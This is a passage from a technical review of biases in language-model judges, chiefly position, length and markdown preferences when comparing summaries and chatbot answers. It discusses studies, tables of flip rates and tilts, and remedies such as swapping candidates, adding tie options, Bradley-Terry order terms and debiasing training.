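A judge of summaries usually also reads the source article, and where the article appears in the prompt can change which candidate position the judge favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open-weight models summarise 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025. The target length for each summary was a tenth of the article's length. Because judges tend to favour longer summaries, a program counted the words in each draft and sent back for revision any that were more than 10% off the target. All but four of the 800 summaries ended up within that range.

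Pairing each model's summary with every other model's gave six pairs per article, or 1,200 in all. Four judges had to choose the better summary in each pair and could not declare a tie. They saw each pair in both orders and in two layouts, with the article before or after the summaries. The tilt in the last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Judge | Article | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Flip rate | Tilt |
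|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.2% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.159 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.067 |
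| GPT-OSS-120B | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.005 |

The flip rates range from 24% to 53%. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes before the summaries and the second when it comes after them. One of the seven is weak evidence, since GPT-OSS-120B favoured the second slot by only one percentage point.

A firmer result is that moving the article from before the summaries to after them shifted all four judges towards the second slot. With DeepSeek-V3.1, this turned a strong preference for the first slot into a clear preference for the second. With GPT-4o-mini, the exception to the pattern, it strengthened an existing preference for the second slot.

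Neither layout was better for every judge. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini flipped much less when the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped much less when it came last, and GPT-OSS-120B flipped about equally often in both.

Chance explains some of these flips. Zarei and colleagues ran the same prompts three times on 50 of the articles, with the article last. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between runs, far below its flip rate of 45.9%. GPT-OSS-120B changed 14.9%, so well over half of its flips may be due to chance. That would also explain why its flips were split so evenly between the two slots.

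The verdicts that stayed the same when the candidates were swapped rarely contradicted one another. The researchers looked at every set of three summaries of the same article and kept those on which the judge was consistent for all three pairs. Only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets in each setting qualified. At most 1.7% of the qualifying sets in any setting formed a cycle, in which the first summary beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

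### Position as a fallback

Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that judges use when they must name a winner but see too little difference in quality. A further test, again without ties, fits this view. The judges had to pick a winner on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency separately, which gives them little to go on when, for example, both summaries are fluent. They flipped more often in seven of the eight settings, and GPT-4o-mini's flip rate reached 82% with the article last.

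The pairs on which judges flipped were only slightly more similar on average than the stable pairs, though judges might flip mainly on the most similar pairs if position is a fallback. The researchers represented each summary as a list of numbers and measured how similar the two lists in each pair were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for stable ones, and flipped pairs were more similar in only five of the eight settings. A second measure, which compares who did what to whom in the two texts, gave averages of 0.375 and 0.371.

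This result is weak evidence against the fallback explanation. Nearly all the pairs were close to paraphrases, so similarity varied little between them. Similarity is also a poor guide to differences in quality, since two summaries can be almost identical except that one gets a crucial fact wrong. A better test would use pairs with a wide range of known quality gaps. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they can't tell which of their pairs differed in quality.

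### What might cause the bias inside the model

The fallback explanation accounts for when the order matters but not for which position has the advantage. One proposed cause is that attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on other tokens as it reads, reaches only earlier tokens. The model can therefore use the first candidate when reading the second, but not the reverse. Zheng and colleagues suspected that either this asymmetry or the training data caused position bias, but they tested neither.

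Zarei and colleagues cite research in which this backward-only attention favoured early parts of the text, and research in which models used information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle.

Neither effect on its own predicts their results. An advantage for early text would favour the first summary in both layouts, but when the article came last, all four judges leaned towards the second summary, one of them barely. Weak use of the middle would favour whichever summary is nearer to an end of the prompt, which is the second summary when the article comes first and the first summary when it comes last. The judges leaned the other way in seven of the eight settings.

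These predictions assume that a candidate benefits when the model makes better use of its text, although better use could also expose the candidate's faults. But Shi and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt that weak use of the middle of the prompt is the main cause of position bias. They found that prompt length had little effect on the bias, whereas weak use of the middle should get worse as the prompt gets longer.

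The slot next to the article has an advantage, perhaps because a model can more easily check a summary against nearby text. This is only a guess, since Zarei and colleagues varied the layout without examining the model's internal computations. One could test it by placing unrelated text between the article and the nearer summary.

There is better evidence that the candidates' names are a cause of position bias, though only for one old model. Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt to separate the effect of the name from that of the position. The share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11%, and the share on which it favoured the second rose from zero to 29%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A". Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4.

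Written reasons can also change the form the bias takes. In their study of mean and mode scores, Wang and colleagues used the probabilities GPT-4o gave each choice on RewardBench to compare its preferences between the two orders. The average difference was about 0.09 both with and without brief reasons. But the average squared difference, which gives more weight to large changes, was 0.083 with reasons and 0.037 without.

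Swapping the order of the answers more often reversed GPT-4o's preference almost completely when it gave reasons, and more often changed only its confidence when it didn't. This is consistent with brief reasons narrowing a judge's probability distribution.

### Why some recent studies find little bias

Some 2026 results seem to show that position bias has largely disappeared in newer judges, but much of their contrast with Zarei and colleagues' results comes from what the studies measure. Norman and colleagues report tilts of 0.002 to 0.192 across 21 judges. Soumik (2026) calls the bias negligible in all five models tested in *Judging the Judges*, a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues.

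A judge with a low tilt can still flip on many pairs. In Zarei and colleagues' results, GPT-5-mini had a tilt of only 0.019 with the article first, yet it flipped on 27% of pairs. Norman and colleagues' tilts may measure something slightly different from the tilt defined above. They report a tilt of 0.057 on MT-Bench for Llama 3.3 70B and a flip rate of 0.077. If both figures came from the same forced choices, the tilt couldn't be more than half the flip rate. However, they come from separate parts of the study, and ties may have affected one or both.

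Soumik's test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. The bias score, which was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, was at most 0.04 for every judge. This test is easy to pass because a judge can detect that the two texts are the same and declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues report that the judges of 2023 also called identical answers a tie every time, but were inconsistent on between about 35% and 75% of the pairs of similar answers.

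Ties also complicate the count when the answers differ. When Zarei and colleagues allowed ties, GPT-5-mini picked a different winner after the order was swapped on 13% of pairs with the article first, down from 27% without ties. On another 26% of pairs, its verdict was a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Allowing ties therefore either halved the effect of the order or increased it to 39%, depending on whether those pairs count as changed verdicts.

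The effect of order also depends on the texts and the prompt. *BayesJudge* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the biases of human and model judges, found that Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on candidate order for 908 SummEval samples. The model chose whichever text came second in both orders for 794 of these samples, and whichever came first in both orders for one. But Norman and colleagues found a tilt of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench.

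As in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot on SummEval, by 273 samples to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also favoured it, but much less strongly, by 68 to 38. A judge's low order bias on chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence that it will be fair when it compares summaries.

### Lists of three or more candidates

Order can matter in more ways in listwise judging, because a list has more positions than a pair. Shi and colleagues gave four judges lists of three MT-Bench answers and rotated each list so that every answer appeared once in each position. They counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same winner all three times.

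| Judge | Consistent on pairs | Consistent on lists of three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 34% |

The test on lists is stricter than the test on pairs, so lower consistency on lists doesn't necessarily mean more bias. Leaving ties aside, a judge that guessed at random would be consistent on half of the pairs but only one in nine lists, so GPT-4o's 68% on lists is arguably better than its 76% on pairs. The steep drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo looks like a real weakness, and the model also failed to give a usable answer 12% of the time.

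Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared to favour the later slots, with preference fairness scores between 0.17 and 0.33. For lists, this score compares the first slot with the other two combined. A judge choosing at random would pick one of the later slots two-thirds of the time, so the positive scores may come partly from how the measure is defined.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on longer lists of six or seven answers. For each pair of answers in a list, they correlated the distance between their positions with GPT-4o's preference between them. When GPT-4o ranked the list directly, it favoured earlier answers on all three test sets, with correlations of 0.118, 0.105 and 0.056. When it first compared every pair in writing, the correlations fell slightly, to 0.092, 0.100 and 0.041. Like the tilt, these correlations can miss order effects that cancel out across lists.

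Direct ranking was still the more accurate method, so whatever the written comparisons gained in fairness between slots, they lost more in other errors.

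## Correcting for the order of the candidates

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order, and combine the results. If the judge slightly prefers Summary B when B comes first and strongly prefers Summary C when C comes first, whether C wins depends on how the software combines the two judgments.

### Three ways to combine the calls

Under the tie rule, a summary wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this rule first among its remedies. A second method has the judge score both summaries in each call, then averages each summary's two scores. A third averages each possible verdict's probability over the two orders, then picks the most probable verdict.

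| Rule | B shown first | C shown first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie on disagreement | B wins | C wins | Tie |
| Average the scores | B 4, C 3 | B 2, C 4 | B 3.0, C 3.5: C wins |
| Average the probabilities | B 0.60, C 0.40 | B 0.10, C 0.90 | B 0.35, C 0.65: C wins |

All three rules take two calls per pair, so comparing every pair among 16 summaries takes 240 calls instead of 120. The tie rule requires only the judge's written verdict, while averaging probabilities requires access to them or enough repeated runs to estimate them.

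In their study of mean and mode scores, Wang and colleagues tested whether to combine the two orders before or after choosing a verdict. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, gave brief reasons and could declare a tie. Combining the verdicts from the two orders gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. On MT-Bench, averaging first raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%. Both methods give the same result when the two orders produce the same verdict, so all of the gain comes from pairs on which the verdicts differed.

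Naming a winner on those pairs still risks an error. A tie earns half a point of accuracy, so naming a winner improves accuracy if the winner is right more than half the time. The squared error is 0.25 for a tie and 1 for a wrong winner, so naming a winner reduces it only if the winner is right more than 75% of the time. On RewardBench, averaging first raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. Together, the changes in accuracy and squared error imply that averaging turned a tie into a winner on about three-quarters of the pairs, and that about 72% of those winners were right. That is good enough for ranking systems over many pairs, but a user who acts on single verdicts may prefer the ties.

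### What swapping cannot recover

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the position bias, because each candidate appears once in the favoured slot. But it can't create a preference between the candidates if the judge had none. If the judge gives whichever summary comes first a probability of 0.8, both summaries average 0.5, and the user has no basis for choosing between them.

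The tie rule doesn't raise average accuracy either. Suppose one candidate in each pair is better and the judge must name a winner in each call. When swapping the candidates flips the verdict, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong. A single call in a random order would be right on half of those pairs on average, which gives the same score as counting each tie as half a point. If a tie counts as an error, accuracy falls by half the flip rate.

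Soumik found a loss of this kind on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better. Swapping lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 4 to 13 points. GPT-4o lost 11.1 points, which would correspond to a flip rate of about 22% if ties counted as errors.

Showing each pair once, in a random order, also cancels the position bias on average, and needs half as many judgments as showing it in both orders. This may be enough for ranking chatbots over thousands of questions, but not for choosing which answer a user sees.

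A judge may also pick the same candidate in both orders by luck. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, interpret inconsistent verdicts as a sign that the judge is guessing, and report that such verdicts become more common as the task gets harder. But a judge that guesses at random picks the same candidate in both orders on about half of the pairs. A flip rate of 20% could therefore mean that the judge guessed on 40% of the pairs and happened to pick the same candidate twice on half of those.

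### Several samples, both positions and some human help

In their 2023 study of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Wang and colleagues combined swapping with two other remedies. The judge first explained its evaluation and then scored both answers, whereas the usual prompt at the time asked for the scores first. The software drew k such evaluations in each order at temperature 1. An answer's final score was the average over all 2k evaluations:

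final score = Σ (score in first position + score in second position) / 2k

The sum runs over the k samples, and the answer with the higher average wins. The third remedy sends the least stable cases to people. With k = 3, each question has six verdicts, each a win, a tie or a loss for the first chatbot. The software measures how mixed they are by their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of the six verdicts in each category. Six wins have an entropy of 0, five wins and a loss have 0.45, and three wins and three losses have 0.69. A judge that always prefers the first slot would produce three wins and three losses, so the software would flag the question. If all six samples used the same order, this judge would give the same verdict each time, and the entropy would be 0 despite the bias.

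Three of the researchers labelled the answers of Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions. The table gives the judges' agreement with the majority label.

| Method | Samples per question | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 1 | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first | 1 | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, one order | 3 | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, one order | 6 | 60.9% | 55.6% |
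| Explanation first, both orders | 6 | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| The same, with people deciding 20% | 6 | 73.8% | 71.3% |

The fairest test of swapping compares six samples in one order with three in each order, so that the total number of samples is the same. Using both orders added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or between one and three questions out of 80. Most of the improvement came from the explanation and the extra samples. Asking for the explanation first also made ChatGPT's verdicts depend less on the order of the candidates. With that prompt and three samples per order, 35% of its verdicts changed after a swap, compared with 82.5% under the original prompt. Later studies of other judges found no general advantage in asking for reasons first, so this part of the method may not help other models.

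The last row overstates how much the human help improved the results. The researchers marked the results against the same majority labels that they used as the human decisions, so the 16 questions sent to people were bound to be marked correct. Sending 16 random questions to people would have raised GPT-4 to about 70% and ChatGPT to about 67%. The entropy rule therefore accounts for roughly four points for each model. That is still a useful gain, and it shows that unstable verdicts are more often wrong.

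The whole procedure cost an estimated $18.30 with ChatGPT, compared with $30 for one person to label all 80 questions. On average, a single person agreed with the majority on 71.7% of the questions. This figure is slightly inflated because each person's vote helped to form the majority.

### An Equal option and a reflection on each summary

Zarei and colleagues tried to reduce flips in the comparison of summaries of *Guardian* articles by adding an Equal option and a preliminary step they call reflection. The judge first reads the article with one summary and writes a short paragraph on its consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without giving a score or naming a winner. It does the same for the other summary. It then receives the article, both summaries and both reflections, and chooses the first summary, the second or a tie on each criterion.

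The judge writes each reflection without seeing the other summary, so the order of the pair can't affect the reflections, and the same two can be used for both orders. One pair therefore takes four calls instead of two.

The main measure, total order disagreement, is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders plus the share on which it declares a tie in only one order. Combining the two remedies cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% across the four judges and two layouts, compared with criterion-by-criterion judging with neither remedy.

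In the table below, a clear winner is a summary that wins in both orders. The first two columns of results come from prompts without reflection or an Equal option, and all figures are percentages of pairs.

| Judge | Article | Disagreement, one overall verdict | Disagreement, by criterion | Disagreement, both remedies | Clear winners, reflection only | Clear winners, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
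| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 28.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 38.4 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 45.9 | 82.2 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 27.1 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 73.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 48.6 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 65.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Before | 25.2 | 32.8 | 11.4 | 59.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | After | 23.7 | 34.1 | 12.1 | 60.8 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 53.2 | 40.3 | 18.1 | 54.9 | 23.2 |
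| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 32.7 | 37.5 | 13.0 | 69.1 | 29.2 |

Asking about each criterion separately had usually raised disagreement, so part of the reported reduction only reverses that increase. Compared with asking for a single overall verdict, the combination still lowered disagreement in seven settings, but raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

Neither remedy was reliable alone. When the judge gave an overall verdict, adding the Equal option raised total disagreement in six of the eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose Equal for only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The new wording evidently strengthened its preference for the first slot.

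Combining reflection with the Equal option also removed most of the clear winners. The judges picked a clear winner on 37% to 73% of pairs with reflection alone, but on only 9% to 29% with both. The number of clear winners fell by 58% to 80%, depending on the setting. On more than half of the pairs, the judge chose a tie in both orders.

Some of those lost winners were probably lucky guesses, so losing them does no harm. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which studies judges that favour answers with citations, uses pairs of known quality to distinguish harmless ties from harmful ones. It treats a tie as resistance to bias when the answers are equivalent, and as a lost ability to tell them apart when they differ moderately in quality. Zarei and colleagues had no such quality labels, but in their test of overall verdicts, the answers in pairs that judges called ties in both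 orders were somewhat more similar than those in other pairs, which suggests that the ties were not arbitrary.

The ties also obscure the bias in the remaining verdicts. GPT-4o-mini named a winner both times for some pairs, and in 42% to 51% of those pairs it picked the same slot twice, about as often as a coin toss would. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the range was 7% to 21%. Disagreement was much higher on informativeness (a median of 43%) than on fluency (4%), where the judges mostly declared ties.

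All of these figures measure whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. A judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent but useless. The experiment has no human ratings, so it can't show whether the remedies bring the verdicts closer to people's.

### Estimating the effect of order and removing it

A statistical model can estimate the effect of order from many verdicts and subtract it. The standard model for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each item i a quality score sᵢ. If p is the probability that item i beats item j, then:

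ln(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when both items are equally likely to win. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term b for the judge's preference for the first slot:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + b, if i comes first

ln(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ − b, if i comes second

A positive b favours the first slot and a negative b favours the second. In the example above, the probability that B wins is 0.60 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.41 and −2.20. Their average, −0.90, is the difference in quality between B and C. Half the gap between the two log-odds, 1.30, is b. Without b, the probability that B wins is 0.29.

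Averaging the two probabilities gave 0.35 instead. Both methods give the same winner for a pair seen in both orders, but averaging moves the result closer to 0.5. This distortion matters when the software combines many pairs into one ranking, because a single quality score per item generally can't reproduce the averaged probabilities.

It also follows from the model that order matters most on close pairs. If b = 1 and two items are equally good, an item has a 73% chance of winning when it comes first and a 27% chance when it comes second. If the item is better by 4 on the log-odds scale, its chances are 99% and 95%.

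In practice, the software fits each judge's scores and its b together, choosing the values that make all its verdicts most probable. It doesn't need every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three log-odds add up to

(s_A − s_B + b) + (s_B − s_C + b) + (s_C − s_A + b) = 3b

The qualities cancel and b remains. But if a judge compares every chatbot with the same opponent, and that opponent always comes second, no calculation can separate the effect of the other chatbots' answers on their wins from the effect of their position.

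*BayesJudge* estimates a similar term from swapped pairs of SummEval summaries. The values are −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these are also log-odds, the judges would pick the second of two equally good summaries 53%, 64% and 91% of the time.

Using a single b for each judge is a strong assumption, since moving the article within the prompt can reverse which slot a judge favours. A user should estimate b separately for each prompt layout and type of task. The model in *DIAL* also leaves out ties.

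Removing b gives the judge's own preferences, which may still differ from people's. The second part of the method therefore uses a small number of human comparisons. The software first extracts what the judges have in common, a consensus score μᵢ for each chatbot. The simplest version then assumes that people's scores are a multiple of the consensus:

human score of chatbot i = c × μᵢ

With 20 chatbots, we only have to estimate one number, c, from people's comparisons, rather than 19 separate differences. This requires much less human labelling, but it can't correct the ranking. Changing c stretches or shrinks the gaps between chatbots, and their order changes only if c is negative, which reverses it completely.

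The adaptive version lets the human comparisons change the consensus itself. It minimises

error on human comparisons + λ × error on judges' comparisons

A larger λ gives more weight to the judges relative to people. The software chooses λ by estimating how well each value would predict a human comparison left out of the fit. The judges' weight should fall as human data accumulates, because more human comparisons reduce the random error in that data but not the error in the judges' consensus.

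Cai and colleagues tested the method on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, covering chatbots in Chatbot Arena (a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots), MT-Bench and PandaLM. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges and showed 95% of the pairs in the same order. A model that did not account for order then predicted people's preferences much less accurately, while the accuracy of the version with b stayed stable.

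On Chatbot Arena, the method ranked the chatbots well even with few human comparisons. Fewer than 800 human comparisons didn't always give a usable fit on their own, because a chatbot that loses every comparison gets a score of minus infinity. With only 2,000 of the judges' verdicts, the simple version hardly improved with more human comparisons, but the adaptive version improved more.

This correction applies to rankings of chatbots, so it doesn't settle which of two particular answers is better. It also works for position only because the experimenter can vary the order. Swapping two answers doesn't change their length, so it can't show how much a long answer's length helped it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds terms for features such as how elaborate an answer is, and examines when the data can separate their effects from the effect of quality.

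### Training a judge to ignore the order

Training can make the judge itself less sensitive to order, so that a single call is more trustworthy. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. The model first learned from worked judgments with explicit rubrics. It then learned from pairs of judgments on the same question, one preferred and one rejected, where the researchers had varied features that should not matter, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for pairwise verdicts that matched the reference scores of the two answers.

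Yang and colleagues report that agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, which targets order and similar biases, agreement reached 75.7%, so that stage added only about one point. The judge's pointwise scores matched its pairwise verdicts in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6%. Yang and colleagues call this consistency, but it does not measure whether verdicts stay the same when the candidates are swapped. They report no flip rate, so the size of any reduction in position bias is unknown.

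In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers, each shown in both orders, and included a reward that the judge earned only if it picked the better answer both times. On JudgeBench, where guessing would get 25% of pairs right in both orders, the judges' share rose from 32.3% to 42.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 48.6% to 60.0% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

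These gains come partly from fewer flips and partly from better judgment in general, since the training also taught the models to reason about the answers. An earlier judge, trained from the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same data by another method, had already scored 56.6%. The much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9% without this training.

Xu and colleagues changed the training algorithm. In the usual method, a judge produces several verdicts on one prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable. This fails for a judge that always picks the first answer. Its verdicts on a prompt are all right if the better answer comes first and all wrong if it comes second. Either way, every reward equals the average, so the judge learns nothing.

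Their version also compares rewards across the two orders. If every verdict is wrong in one order and right in the other, the overall average reward is one half, so the training still penalises the wrong verdicts. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7% on tests of judging reasoning.

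## Preferences for length, formatting and the judge's own writing

Swapping two candidates cancels the effect of their order, but a judge that favours long answers will favour them in either position. Such a preference is hard to measure because it may be justified. A longer answer often contains more, and the strongest model in a test may rank its own answers first because they are the best. An experiment therefore has to change one feature while holding quality constant, or compare the judge's preferences with those of people or other judges.

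### Padded and shortened answers

Soumik built 375 pairs of answers and gave them to five judges, which could pick either answer or declare a tie. In 50 of the pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the padded ones 178. The right verdict for these pairs is a tie, so the bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

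In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length, so the judge should pick the longer answer. In the combined method in the table, the judge receives each pair in both orders and is prompted for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, combined method | Picks the complete answer, plain prompt |
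|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

One of the paper's main claims is that all the judges penalised padding, but its results show that three of them favoured it under the plain prompt. The negative scores are small, at a net six pairs out of 50 for Claude and two for GPT-4o. The shortened answers alone can't reveal a length bias, because a judge that always picked the longer text would get every one right.

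The longer version came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score (34 − 16) / 50 = +0.36 regardless of length. But order can't fully explain the preference, because all five judges still favoured the longer version when they saw each pair in both orders. A more serious doubt is whether the padding made the answers worse, since nobody asked people and some readers may like the extra elaboration.

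### Length in ordinary pairs

Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs in the first drafts of their *Guardian* summaries, before they corrected the word counts. Some of this preference for longer summaries was probably deserved, because one of the four models typically wrote less than a quarter of the requested length and must have left out a great deal.

When the models revised these drafts to the target length, the feedback gave only the draft's word count, the target and the difference, so it didn't indicate which facts to add or drop. After five failed attempts, the software started a new conversation with a lower stated limit. The models averaged between 1.4 and 5.1 rounds.

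With the lengths matched, the average gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs. Revision can also change a summary's content, so length may not explain the whole drop in the longer summary's win rate, but the number of revisions had almost no relation to the judges' preferences. Matching lengths works only when the user controls how the candidates are written. Someone comparing chatbots can't rewrite their answers without changing what the comparison measures.

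Norman and colleagues report a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored +0.40 on the padded pairs. Both results can be true because they measure different things. Norman and colleagues correlate the difference in length with the verdict across ordinary MT-Bench answers, which also differ in accuracy and relevance, and these usually matter more than length. Some long answers are more complete and others ramble, so the correlation shows only the net effect. Padded pairs differ in little except length, so they reveal a preference that ordinary pairs can hide.

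This can't fully explain the contrast, because Zarei and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.25 on their uncorrected drafts. Two of their four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, were among the 21. The task may be responsible, since summaries of the same article differ mostly in how much they cover.

The 21 values are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the software reversed the verdicts for the swapped pairs but not the length differences, so the correlations from the two orders largely cancelled when combined. Norman and colleagues themselves warn that one rubric and one measure can't show that length bias has gone away.

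### Markdown and plain prose

Markdown is the notation that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik tested whether judges favour it by showing them 50 pairs of answers, in both orders. The two answers in each pair had the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. A positive score means the judge favoured markdown.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
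|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Most of these effects are far larger than the same judges' position bias on identical answers, which was at most 0.04. GPT-4o's overall score is low partly because it favoured markdown for facts and prose for stories, and these opposite preferences offset each other in the average.

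The preference was strongest on technical questions, where headings and lists might help the reader. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time (63% for one and 50% for the other) and agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Among the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown on 97% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 90%, Claude on 83%, Llama on 73% and GPT-4o on 53%.

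Llama's figure understates its preference for markdown, because it called most of the remaining pairs a tie and chose prose only 3% of the time. The two human annotators never declared a tie. Two is a very small number, and one of them designed the study. But the margin of error on their average is about 13 points, so four of the judges probably favour markdown more than readers would.

### Nine ways of running the judge

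Soumik also compared nine ways of running each judge: a plain prompt, a swap of the two answers, a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, repeated runs of one judge, a panel of different judges, and two combinations. The paper gives full results for five of them. The table shows, in percent, agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench pairs and accuracy on about 200 LLMBar pairs.

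| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
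| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

On MT-Bench, the combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Flash's by 7.5, and both gains remain significant after correction for the 20 comparisons. Swapping alone added 0.7 to 4.7 points, and the rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. With the combined method, Flash cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, a fifteenth of Claude's cost. Flash's agreement was 1.5 points higher than Claude's, a difference well within the margin of error.

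Ties explain part of the pattern. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while four of the judges did so on 3% or 4% with the plain prompt, so those judges had to disagree with people on most of the tied pairs. The combined method turns conflicting verdicts into ties and raised the four judges' share of ties to between 16% and 21%. Claude called as many ties as people did with the plain prompt but half as many with the combined method, which suggests that its original ties were often on pairs that people didn't call ties.

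On LLMBar, where every tie counts as an error, the combined method lowered three judges' scores by 7 to 13 points. Swapping alone lowered scores by 1.5 to 11.1 points according to the paper's table, although its text gives the range as 4 to 13. Reasoning without a swap was the safest choice because it never lowered the score on either test set.

Better agreement with people did not mean less bias. Under the combined method, Claude's markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely moved, while four of the five judges leaned further towards padded answers. Reasoning alone reduced the markdown scores to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Pro, still a strong preference. Soumik therefore recommends converting the answers to the same format before judging them. This makes sense unless the user also wants to assess the formatting.

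### Whether judges favour their own text

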